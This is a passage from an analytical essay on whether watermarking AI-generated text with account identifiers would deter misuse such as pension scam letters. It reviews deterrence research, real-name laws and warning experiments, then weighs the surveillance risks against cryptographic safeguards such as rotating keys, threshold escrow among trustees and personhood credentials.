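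Nagin's conclusion applies to being caught, and there is little evidence about the steps that follow. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department, reports no evidence that deterrence grows when conviction becomes more likely. The last row of the table may therefore overstate the deterrent effect. The fraudster's chance of being identified is one in 20, ten times the chance of being punished, and identification can do harm even without punishment if family, friends or an employer find out. That would worry a man who sends false clinical reports about an ex-girlfriend more than a gang in another country.

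Once there is a match, a provider can also ban the account without waiting for a court, which makes some penalty almost certain. But Nagin points out that a penalty still has to be severe enough to deter people, and a ban matters little to a fraudster who can open another account in a minute.

The best evidence that the risk of being caught deters people comes from police patrols. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at the places with the most crime, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. However, patrols discourage people before they act. Tracing a text happens after the misuse, as an arrest does, and Nagin finds only limited evidence that arresting offenders deters others.

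Fraud may also respond less to policing than street crime does. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud changed less. A chatbot that refuses a suspicious request, or warns the user while they are typing it, is more like a police patrol than a hidden mark is.

Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, agrees that deterrence often works and that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. But Tyler adds that researchers regard deterrence as an expensive way to achieve small gains in compliance, and that other approaches work at least as well for less.

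### What the fraudster believes

The fraudster doesn't know the risk is one in 200, and will act on what they believe it is. Apel, in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*, finds that people have an imperfect idea of the legal penalties but do notice changes in enforcement, especially for things they do themselves. But *Arrested Development* cites several studies that found no relationship between the actual risk of punishment and the risk people perceive, and it criticises reviews by Apel and Nagin for dismissing those results.

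If the sceptics are right, one widely reported arrest might deter more people than doubling the watermark's accuracy. But people's fear could fade with experience. If each letter carried a one in 200 risk of consequences, 78% of people who posted 50 letters would face none, and many would conclude that they were safe.

Convincing people that they are more likely to be punished may not be enough to deter them either. One study in Nagin's review found that when young American men reached the age for adult courts, they thought they were 5.2 percentage points more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, but there was no convincing change in the offences they reported committing.

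At present, providers' public statements can only lower the perceived risk of being traced. Google and Anthropic say their text watermarks do not identify customers, so a fraudster who believes them has no reason to fear being traced through the watermark, though they may still fear being traced through their chat history.

### The trial nobody has published

No published trial appears to have compared misuse of an AI system between users who were told their output was traceable and users who were told nothing. The watermarking papers don't provide this evidence either. *CLMTracing* (2025), for example, makes a case for enforcement, arguing that companies need to trace misuse of code-writing models to individual users so that they can revoke access or take legal action.

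The nearest evidence from a chatbot is OpenAI's finding that a text detector would put off nearly a third of ChatGPT users. That figure assumed that ChatGPT had watermarks and a rival didn't (quoted in Willison, 2024). The question was hypothetical and covered every kind of use, not just misuse. Honest users also had a reason to object, since 69% expected the technology to produce false accusations.

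A large provider could run a proper trial fairly easily. Suppose one new user in 1,000 misuses the service and a notice about tracing would reduce that by a fifth. The provider would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be about one in 500 of the 180 million users ChatGPT reportedly had. Measuring misuse would be harder, because users who had seen the notice might word their prompts more innocently or write their worst letters elsewhere.

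Until someone runs that trial, the evidence has to come from other settings in which people learned that they could be traced.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea came close to running a national test of traceability. In 2005 it began requiring people to verify their identity before posting on election forums, after rumours and defamation spread during the 2002 presidential campaign. It extended the rule to sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day in July 2007, and to those with more than 100,000 in 2009. The number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

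Users verified their identity with their resident registration number, but most sites still let them post under a nickname. Their real names were hidden from readers, but investigators could trace them through the site. An account number hidden in AI text would work in much the same way. The penalties for online libel were substantial, at up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $20,000).

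In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim compared two popular forums, one that used nicknames and one that had always displayed real names. The law should have made little difference on the second. They searched for 34 swear words in posts from the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for a matching period in 2006 to see how much swearing varied without the law.

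| Posts containing swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

The share of posts with swearing fell by more than a quarter on the nickname forum, although it had risen there at the same time of year in 2006. It did not fall on the real-name forum. We would expect this pattern if people were swearing less because they had just become easier to trace.

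Other figures in the study are less encouraging. Over six months, the share of posts with swearing on the nickname forum fell from 5.58% to 3.26%, but the number of such posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month because the forum became much busier.

The law also seems to have had little effect on people who were already swearing. Cho and Kim identified 199 users who swore on the nickname forum in the month before the law. In the following month, 32% of them swore again, compared with 30% of the equivalent group in 2006. People who had posted only once became less likely to swear again, but the heaviest posters became more likely to. Some of the overall improvement may therefore have come from a change in who was posting.

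It is also unclear how much the law changed anyone's actual risk. Most large South Korean sites already verified identities at sign-up, so existing users did not have to do anything new. If they behaved better, it may have been because the publicity reminded them they could be traced. That would support the idea that perceived risk matters most, but the effect could then fade as people forgot.

Swearing is a poor proxy for fraud because people often swear on impulse and lose nothing by stopping, while a fraudster who stops writing scam letters loses income.

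The system also made users' personal data a target for thieves. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, including resident registration numbers. The Constitutional Court struck down the law in August 2012. It found no clear sign that illegal posts had decreased, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites where the law did not apply.

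### Names, nicknames and lasting accounts

China imposed real-name registration on all internet services in March 2015. *The Value of Social Media Anonymity* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied its effect on Guba, the country's most popular stock forum. Users posted less, and their posts became shorter, less original and less specific. Negative posts declined more than positive ones.

This is good evidence that people write differently when the authorities can identify them. But the remaining posts also predicted bad company results less accurately, so the rule probably suppressed accurate warnings as well as rumours. People had reason to be careful, since in January 2018 police used a doctor's registered identity to make an arrest over a post that questioned the safety of a medicinal liquor.

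Displaying people's names publicly is a different policy from making them traceable, and it does not reliably make them more polite. In *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) analysed 532,197 comments on a German petition site. The site asked everyone for a real name and address but let them hide their name from the public. Those who showed their names used slightly more aggressive language than those who hid them. Rost and colleagues suggest that the angriest writers believed they were defending shared values and wanted to be credible.

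The commenters chose whether to show their names, so the study doesn't establish whether showing a name made anyone more aggressive. It also doesn't test traceability, because the site had asked both groups to identify themselves. Even so, about one comment in five contained an aggressive expression. Someone who uses a chatbot to write propaganda for a cause they believe in may likewise have no wish to hide.

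MIT Media Lab's *The Real Name Fallacy* concludes that thirty years of experiments do not support compulsory real names, and warns that requiring them could increase discrimination and harassment. Some comparisons of newspaper comment sections do find that named commenters are more civil than anonymous ones, but this may simply be because different people use different sites.

The Huffington Post's comment section suggests that a lasting account may matter more than a legal name. The site originally let people open new accounts easily. In late 2013 it made them verify their accounts but let them keep their pseudonyms, and in 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook, where real names appeared. Alfred Moore and colleagues analysed about 45 million comments and found the best discussion in the middle period, when a banned troll couldn't immediately return under a new nickname.

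An AI provider that allowed each person only one account could get the same benefit without marking any text.

Newer proposals try to limit identity checks to the people who can do the most harm. In *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes*, Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025) want governments to require private identity checks only for accounts with a large audience. They note that volunteer moderators on Reddit already impose stricter rules as their communities grow. That makes the proposal look workable, but it doesn't show that the checks would deter anyone. An account that posts a letter on a small pensioners' forum would also probably have too few readers to be checked.

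### Warnings at the moment of decision

Experiments with warning messages come closest to isolating the effect of telling people they can be traced. Jeremy Prichard and colleagues (*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users*, 2022) set up a decoy website that offered "barely legal" pornography. They randomly assigned 419 people who tried to visit it to see one of four warnings or none.

Without a warning, 27% of visitors turned back. A message that police can track IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, multiplied the odds of turning back by 2.64, which works out to about 49% of visitors. A message that the pornography might be illegal had about the same effect, with 52% turning back. Mentioning tracing had no obvious advantage over mentioning the law.

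A second decoy site offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Some visitors saw a warning that did not mention tracing but said that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal. According to *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, 60% of the men who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43% of those who saw the text alone and 38% of those who saw the text with an animation.

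These effects are large for a message of one or two sentences. But about half of the people who read that police could track them still tried to enter the first site, and the researchers couldn't see whether those who turned back went somewhere else. The visitors were also tempted by something of borderline legality, and many may have just been curious. A message like this may do less to deter a fraudster who has already planned a pension scam.

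Threats of arrest seem to have less effect where people don't expect to be traced. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested warning messages on a search engine for Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. During the 70-day campaign, about 1.7 million searches for child sexual abuse material triggered a warning. Some warnings mentioned the risk of arrest, while others described the harm to children or the help available.

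The rate of banned searches did not differ detectably between messages, and it did not change when the campaign began. Ó Ciardha and colleagues consider threats of tracing less credible on Tor, where tracking an address isn't feasible. The messages did increase the share of warnings that led to a click on a link to help, from 8.7% to 15.7%, though part of the rise came from a clearer layout. The site does not track individuals, so the experiment could have missed some people who stopped searching.

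Google had more success on the ordinary web. In February 2025, in eleven regions, it changed its warning on searches for child sexual abuse material from a message about reporting the material to one about the consequences of seeking it and where to get help. Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, found that the change reduced repeat searches in the same session by 3.8 percentage points. Because both messages were warnings, this figure measures the gain from improving the message, not the full effect of showing a warning.

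People who break into computers are harder to deter. David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for intruders to attack, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another, some of which displayed a warning after a break-in. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) reports that the warning shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave at once or break in less often. In a later experiment, described in Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon*, a warning had no significant effect on whether intruders looked around the system or changed file permissions.

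Criminologists call the shorter visits restrictive deterrence, where offenders limit an offence to reduce their risk but don't stop committing it. A fraudster who heard about account marks might similarly send shorter letters or reword them, which would make the mark harder to read without making the pensioners any safer.

Interviews with offenders also show how easily people ignore warnings. Most participants in *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* had never seen one, and the rest described closing the page or carrying on. But everyone interviewed had offended, so the interviews can't show how many other people a warning had stopped.

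To reach people earlier, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts from late 2017 to mid-2018 that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, services that knock a website offline for a small fee. The adverts explained that using a booter is a crime. Ben Collier and colleagues (2019) found that attacks in the UK stopped growing during the campaign while those in the US continued to rise. Many booter customers are teenagers, who may not have realised that they were breaking the law or that the police were interested. The campaign was not a randomised trial, however, so some other change in one of the two countries may explain the difference.

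### Dots, film copies and SIM cards

Manufacturers and governments have put tracing marks on other things for decades. Many colour laser printers print tiny yellow dots on every page that encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. In 2017, readers found these dots on a secret US intelligence report that The Intercept had published.

The printer's tracking dots could have helped identify the source, but the FBI's account relied on logs. Six people had printed the report, and one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had been in contact with the news site from a work computer. Printer makers had said little about the dots, so they could have deterred few people.

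Film studios openly put a different watermark on each screener, a preview copy of a new film sent to people who vote for awards. In 2004, watermarks in leaked films led investigators to the actor Carmine Caridi, and the Academy that awards the Oscars expelled him. Screeners kept leaking. In 2015, investigators traced a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* to a film executive, who denied having seen the disc.

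Conditions for deterrence are unusually good here, because the voters know their copies are marked, the studio knows who the voters are, and a leak could end a career. The marks may well have prevented many leaks, but nobody knows how many, because the studios had no comparable group of voters with unmarked copies.

SIM registration covers far more people and has a weaker record. In 2009, Mexico began requiring mobile phone users to register their identities, but it dropped the rule about three years later after finding that it had not helped prevent or solve crimes. Criminals could use a stolen phone or a SIM card registered to someone else.

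A list of solved cases is poor evidence of deterrence, because if tracing deterred everyone, there would be no cases to solve. Suppose an AI provider traces 50 fraudsters from 10,000 scam letters. It would report the same 50 successes whether tracing had deterred nobody or had prevented another 10,000 letters.

Bans also complicate the count, because a fraudster who loses an account can't write letters with that chatbot until they get another one, even if they aren't afraid of being caught. Criminologists call this incapacitation. It is a benefit, but the provider gets it only by catching people, whereas deterrence also works on people it never catches.

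### Who would stop and who would switch

Casual misusers are the most likely to stop. Like the visitors to Prichard's decoy sites, and perhaps the teenagers looking for booters, they act on a passing impulse and have something to lose. A notice shown when they ask for something suspicious would probably deter more of them than a sentence in the terms of service. Since a warning about the law worked as well as one about tracing, the provider might get much of this deterrence without putting an account number in the text.

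Employees have the strongest reason to take a mark seriously. At the drug company with its own chatbot, the four chances might be 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for a combined chance of about one in two. No experiment has tested whether a chance that high prevents leaks, and some people have leaked screeners even though they knew the copies carried their mark.

Professional fraudsters are more like the computer intruders, who carried on despite a warning, or the most frequent South Korean posters, who kept swearing. They learn from experience how often people get caught, and they use other people's accounts to avoid the consequences. A state agency's staff have even less to fear because their own government protects them.

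People who stop misusing one chatbot because it can trace them may switch to another. Nagin reports that extra police patrols did not push much crime into nearby streets, and that some of those streets became safer too. This encouraging result may not hold for chatbots, because switching chatbots is much easier than moving to another street, and people who run a model on their own computer don't need an account.

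Britain's age checks for online pornography give some idea of how people respond to verification when they can easily avoid it. In *A Timely Exploratory Study of Young Adults’ Psychosexual Responses*, some participants said they watched less because verification was too much effort. Others used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, or visited sites based abroad. Small obstacles therefore stop some people, though probably those least determined to get access.

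A provider would find it hard to tell people who give up misuse from those who switch to another model. Suppose 100 people would have used its chatbot for fraud, and 20 of them leave because it starts marking text with account numbers. If 12 of those switch to another model and eight give up fraud, the provider will record a 20% fall in misuse, but the number of fraudsters will fall by only 8%.

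## Who could follow a user's writing, and what would limit them

Tracing the pension letter requires running the detector only once. But if each account has its own key, that key marks everything the account holder generates, so anyone who can trace one text can trace the others.

Suppose the police receive the provider's detector and the table that links keys to accounts to investigate the pension letter. If they keep both after closing the case, they can check any text they come across. The nurse may have used the same chatbot to polish a newspaper column on home cooking, write a forum post about debt under a nickname, and translate the unsigned memo, in which case all three texts would match the same key.

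Researchers call this linkability, the ability to tell that two texts came from the same account. It doesn't require the account holder's name. Someone who stole the keys but not the table could still connect the memo to the column, which appears under the nurse's real name.

*Advancing Beyond Identification* (2023) presents an early multi-bit watermark that can link text to a user's account. Its ethics statement says ordinary users may find this tracing "discomforting" because the provider seems to know which user received which text.

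### Sixteen accounts and twelve watermarks

Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) measured how well an observer could follow accounts in this way. In *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they argue that researchers should test whether watermarks can be used this way, as well as whether they can be removed or forged.

The experiment covered twelve zero-bit watermarks, nine for text and three for images. None of these watermarks carries an account number, but each of up to 16 accounts had its own key. All the accounts used the same prompts, so the subject matter couldn't identify them.

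In the first experiment, the observer held the keys and knew which account each belonged to. The observer tested each output against every key and chose the account with the highest score, if that score passed a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of other accounts' outputs. With 16 accounts, the observer identified the right account at least 96% of the time for each of the twelve watermarks.

In the second experiment, the observer had only a collection of texts known to come from each account, with no keys or detector. Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on these texts and then tested whether it could identify which account had produced new ones. For text, they used a watermark that splits the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured halves.

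| Test with 16 accounts | Texts traced to the right account |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 6.25% |
| 100 training texts per account | 11.3% |
| 4,000 training texts per account | 73.0% |
| No watermark | Close to guessing |
| One key shared by all accounts | Close to guessing |

The last two rows show that the classifier had learned the accounts' keys, not some other difference between their texts. For images, the success rate reached 91.0%, but the accounts' marks differed in shape and placement as well as in the random key.

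In another test, the classifier only had to decide whether a text came from one chosen account. It recognised all 100 of that account's texts, but also wrongly matched 48 of the 1,500 texts from other accounts, or 3.2%. At those rates, if the nurse had written one in every 1,000 texts the hospital checked, the hospital would get about 32 wrong matches for each right one.

The need for training texts also protects most people. A weekly columnist would take 77 years to publish 4,000 texts, and after two years an observer would still do little better than guess. A company that posts 40 AI-written product descriptions a day would reach 4,000 in 100 days.

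Aremu and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that thousands of labelled texts exist for a typical user. From the outsider's side, they studied only one text watermark with one setting, assumed that keys never changed, and did not test paraphrased texts. They don't claim to have demonstrated monitoring of a whole population or observed real surveillance. They suspect that marks that preserve the model's probabilities would be harder for outsiders to learn, but have not tested this.

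The greater danger therefore comes from people who hold the keys. Their 96% success rate is for picking one account out of 16, and picking one out of 180 million would require a much stronger mark or a longer text. But an agency that has already narrowed its suspects to 16 people faces the easier task.

### Whether logs already allow this

Aremu and colleagues argue that account marks add a new way of watching people, even when a provider already logs every request and can look up who received a text. The logs stay with the provider and cover only requests to its own service, whereas the mark goes wherever the text goes. Anyone with access to the detector can read the mark, and an outsider who has learned an account's pattern can recognize its text without the provider's help.

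A provider can also search its logs for a text that somebody found elsewhere. But an agency has to ask the provider for each log search, and the provider can refuse or warn the user. If the agency holds the keys, it can check thousands of texts without anyone else knowing.

Aremu and colleagues also consider the objection that naming the author is the whole purpose of such a mark. They accept an authorised trace for a stated purpose, but worry that access granted for one case can be used repeatedly. They want privacy safeguards like those in the EU's Code to cover this access too.

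### Sharing keys and changing them

A provider could limit tracing by giving many accounts the same key. If 10,000 randomly chosen accounts shared each key, ChatGPT's reported 180 million users would need 18,000 keys. A match would narrow the search to 10,000 people, and investigators would need other evidence to find the author.

Sharing keys also makes a match easier to obtain. With far fewer keys, the threshold for the pension letter falls from 265 favoured tokens to about 250. If a mark puts 65% of tokens in the favoured half, almost nine letters in ten would reach the lower threshold, compared with about one in three for the higher threshold that separate keys require.

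However, a group of 10,000 protects the nurse only from an observer with no other clues. If the hospital knows that one of its 3,000 employees wrote the memo, and all of them use the chatbot, there is only a 15% chance that at least one colleague shares the nurse's key. Dividing all users into just ten groups would leave about 300 colleagues under suspicion, but the fraud investigator would learn almost nothing from a key.

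Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, go further and give up tracing individual texts. Their watermark only estimates how much of a large collection a model wrote:

1. A secret key labels every possible text green or red, as if by coin toss.
2. If the model produces a green text, the software always sends it.
3. If the text is red, the software sends it 37% of the time and otherwise tries again.

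About 73% of marked texts are then green, compared with 50% of unmarked ones. A single green text is weak evidence that the text is marked. But if 1,100 of 2,000 forum posts (55%) are green, the estimated share of AI-written posts is (0.55 − 0.50) / (0.73 − 0.50), or about 22%. In tests on 2,000 web texts, nine in ten estimates were within roughly seven percentage points of the true share.

Han and Hashimoto built this for several open-weight models. It can't help with the pension letter, and its protection applies to one text at a time. If someone posted 100 marked texts under one name, about 73 would be green. That is far more than chance would produce, so an observer with the key could tell that the person used the model.

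A provider that wants to keep tracing possible could instead change each account's key every month. Police who kept March's keys couldn't use them to trace a memo written in April. Outsiders would have less to learn from, because even someone who posts daily publishes only about 30 texts under each key. A year of monthly keys for 180 million accounts comes to 2.2 billion keys, but checking them all would raise the threshold for the letter by only three or four tokens.

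Aremu and colleagues note that changing keys breaks the link only for observers who can't see which new key replaced which old one. The provider can see this unless it deletes its records. If it deletes them after six months, both the nurse's and the fraudster's old texts become untraceable. Aremu and colleagues have not tested group keys or key changes as safeguards.

### Limits on the detector

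A provider can also restrict who may run the detector. This prevents most people from using it, but doesn't control what people with access do with it.

*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark designed to limit who can detect it. The provider chooses the detectors in advance, perhaps a court and a regulator, and computes a digital signature that only they can verify. The provider hides the signature in the text one bit at a time, generating short passages until the hash of one matches the next bit.

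The chosen detectors could have produced an equally convincing text themselves, so they can't prove to anyone else that a text carries the mark. If the regulator leaked a result about the nurse's memo, the nurse could deny using the chatbot. A court that wasn't a chosen detector couldn't rely on the result either, so an optional feature lets the provider prove its model wrote a text.

Huang and colleagues implemented their scheme for language models, but it identifies the model, not the account. If it were changed to identify accounts, anyone chosen as a detector could still check a million texts, even when the case concerned only one.

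Keys can also leak. *A Nested Watermark for Large Language Models* (Nagatsuka, Morishita and Sogawa, 2025) describes putting two marks with separate keys into each text, so that the provider can still trace it if one key gets out. The second mark doesn't protect writers from whoever has the leaked key.

### A third party in the middle

Another option is to divide the work between the AI company and an outside body. In the scheme of Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *CredID*, a trusted third party takes part in both marking and checking:

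1. The third party assigns each AI company a secret identity number.
2. When a user sends a request, the company asks the third party for a seed, a number that determines the watermark. It sends details such as the model's name and the time, but not the user's prompt.
3. The third party scrambles the company's identity number into a seed, and the company uses the seed to mark its response.
4. To check a text, the third party sends it to several companies with a table of possible seeds. They report how well each seed fits, and the third party picks the best match.

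As built, *CredID* identifies the company whose model wrote a text, not the customer who requested it. In a test on 1,000 texts, a quarter written by people and the rest by three models, checking with several companies raised the average success rate from 95.4% to 98.5%.

The third party could issue a seed for each account instead, and only the third party would need to know how to read the mark. But the company would still see which seed it used for which customer and could keep its own list. The third party would also become a single target for hackers and court orders, and every company would receive a copy of each suspect text.

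### Signing as a member of a group

Cryptographers have long studied how to keep people anonymous until a dispute arises. In 1991, Chaum and van Heyst introduced group signatures, as Camenisch, in *Efficient and Generalized Group Signatures*, recounts. The basic arrangement, which *Foundations of Group Signatures* sets out formally, works like this:

1. A manager creates one public key for the whole group, and each member gets a different secret key.
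2. A member signs a message with their secret key.
3. Anyone with the public key can check that a member signed the message, but can't tell which member, or whether the same person signed two messages.
4. If there is a dispute, the manager uses a separate secret to reveal the signer.

A chatbot's customers could form such a group. Each request would carry a signature, so the provider would know that a registered customer had sent it but not which one. In some later designs, the manager must prove that it named the right signer, so it can't frame an innocent member.

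The signature is hard to fit into the text. One compact kind of signature takes 1,444 bits, and PURA embedded 36 bits in 200 tokens. At that rate, a text would need about 8,000 tokens to hold the signature, which is twenty times the length of the pension letter.

### Three trustees out of five

A provider could avoid this problem by putting only a short random number, or pseudonym, in the text and locking away the record of whose number it is. Storing a secret with others, who release it only under agreed conditions, is called escrow. With the unlocking key split among five trustees, tracing the pension letter might go as follows:

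1. A court office, a data-protection authority, a university, a consumer group and a press-freedom group create a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a record. The private key, which unlocks it, exists only as five shares.
2. When the fraudster requests the letter, the provider draws a random 50-bit number and hides it in the wording.
3. The provider locks the account number with the trustees' public key, files it under the random number and deletes the unlocked version.
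4. An investigator brings in the letter. The provider reads the random number and finds the locked record, which it can't open.
5. The trustees examine the evidence. Those who agree apply their shares to this one record and hand over the results.
6. Any three results together reveal the account number, while two reveal nothing.

The shares work like points on a curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and the five trustees' shares are the values of 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*² when *x* is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The shares are then 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three trustees can work out its value at *x* = 0, which is the secret. Two trustees can't, because infinitely many such curves pass through any two points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that ensures one or two shares reveal nothing about the secret.

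The trustees never reassemble the private key, because whoever held it could open every record. If the provider draws a new random number for each text, the nurse's column and memo carry unrelated numbers, and nobody can link them without opening both records. Police who kept the detector after the pension case would see only these numbers.

If 180 million users each generated ten texts a day, giving every text a new number would take about 660 billion numbers a year. Fifty bits allow about 1.1 quadrillion, so fewer than one in 1,000 misread numbers would match somebody else's record. The pension letter could probably hold 50 bits if nobody edited it, but a 100-token note couldn't. If each user got one new number a month instead, a year's numbers would fit into 32 bits, but a user's texts from the same month could again be linked.

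The arrangement depends on the provider deleting the unlocked record. If the provider also keeps ordinary chat histories, an investigator can search those without going through the trustees. Group signatures would help, because the provider could store a customer's signature without knowing whose it was, and the trustees would open the signature to identify the customer.

Governments might also pressure the trustees. If each trustee had an independent 10% chance of giving in to an improper demand, the chance that at least three of the five would give in is only 0.9%. But if all five were in the same country, a single law could compel them all. Trustees in several countries would be harder to coerce, but slower to help the pensioners.

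The trustees' standards could also slip, so that they open records for fraud in the first year and for insults to politicians in the fifth. The mathematics can't prevent this, but it requires the trustees to decide on each text separately, so it's possible to publish how many records they open and why.

Forged marks are a further problem. If a fraudster altered a clerk's genuine letter, three honest trustees would still name the clerk. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) argues that existing watermarks' guarantees are too weak for reliable source tracing. The provider could lock a copy of the original text in each record for the trustees to compare, but it would then be storing every user's writing.

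Cryptographers have published group signature schemes that split the power to identify a signer among several parties. No published watermark for language models appears to use such a scheme.

### One person, one account, no name

Some benefits of identity checks don't require anyone to know a name. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without telling the service anything else about them. The issuer, perhaps a government office, gives each person at most one credential.

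To limit people to one account each, the user's software combines a secret in the credential with the name of the service to produce a pseudonym. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation is correct without revealing the secret. The fraudster would get the same pseudonym every time they signed up to one chatbot, so the provider would notice a second account or a banned user's return. With another company's chatbot, they would have a different pseudonym, and the two companies couldn't match the pseudonyms even with the issuer's help.

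If the provider also marked its text, it could trace the pension letter to a pseudonym and ban the fraudster permanently. But the pensioners would have nobody to sue, because the credential is meant to keep its holder anonymous even when the holder has done something wrong.

The limit on accounts also depends on how many issuers a service accepts. A service that accepted credentials from three issuers might let one person open three accounts. People could lend, sell or lose their credentials, so Adler and colleagues want the credentials to expire or require holders to prove themselves again from time to time. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that users of Idena, an earlier system for proving personhood, did rent out their keys.

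Porcelli describes Adler and colleagues' proposal as a concept that has not been deployed, though similar systems exist. World, which scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people. Cloudflare and Apple use Privacy Pass, in which an issuer signs tokens without seeing them, so a website can check the signature but can't learn who received the token. Today's tokens show only that somebody solved a puzzle or owns a genuine device.

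Porcelli wants to issue such tokens to people who hold the EU's new digital identity wallets. Each person would get a limited supply, and a token would show a website only that a person vouches for the visitor. But a token carries no lasting pseudonym, so a chatbot provider couldn't use it to recognise someone it had banned. The version with one pseudonym per site would solve this, but nobody can deploy it yet.

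Even with a perfect credential, a customer who paid by card would still reveal their name to the provider, and a nurse's prompts might reveal the hospital where they work.

### What an auditor would have to inspect

Most of these safeguards depend on how the provider handles its keys, which outsiders can't see. To answer the questions that Nemecek and colleagues raise about Claude's keys, and to find out who could follow a user, an auditor would have to look at several parts of the system:

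| What to inspect | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The software that chooses a key for each request | Whether the choice depends on the account, employer or location |
| The store of secret keys | How many keys exist, and who can copy them |
| Records of key changes | How long each key lasts, and whether anyone can connect old keys to new ones |
| Records of detector use | Who checked which texts, and with what authority |
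| Chat histories and backups | Whether the provider could identify the user without the mark |

A single inspection wouldn't be enough, because the company could give every account its own key the next day. The auditor would have to return without warning, or have the system record every change in a log the company couldn't alter. Nemecek and colleagues report that no body yet exists to carry out or accredit such audits.

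They also say that no outside test can distinguish separate keys from a shared one, but the experiment by Aremu and colleagues suggests a partial exception. Researchers could open 16 accounts, generate 4,000 texts from each with the same prompts, and train a classifier to tell the accounts apart. If the classifier succeeded, and the company was not giving the accounts different models or settings, the accounts would probably have different keys. If it failed, that would not prove that they shared one, because the mark might be too subtle for the classifier to learn, or the company might be giving separate keys only to the people it wanted to watch.
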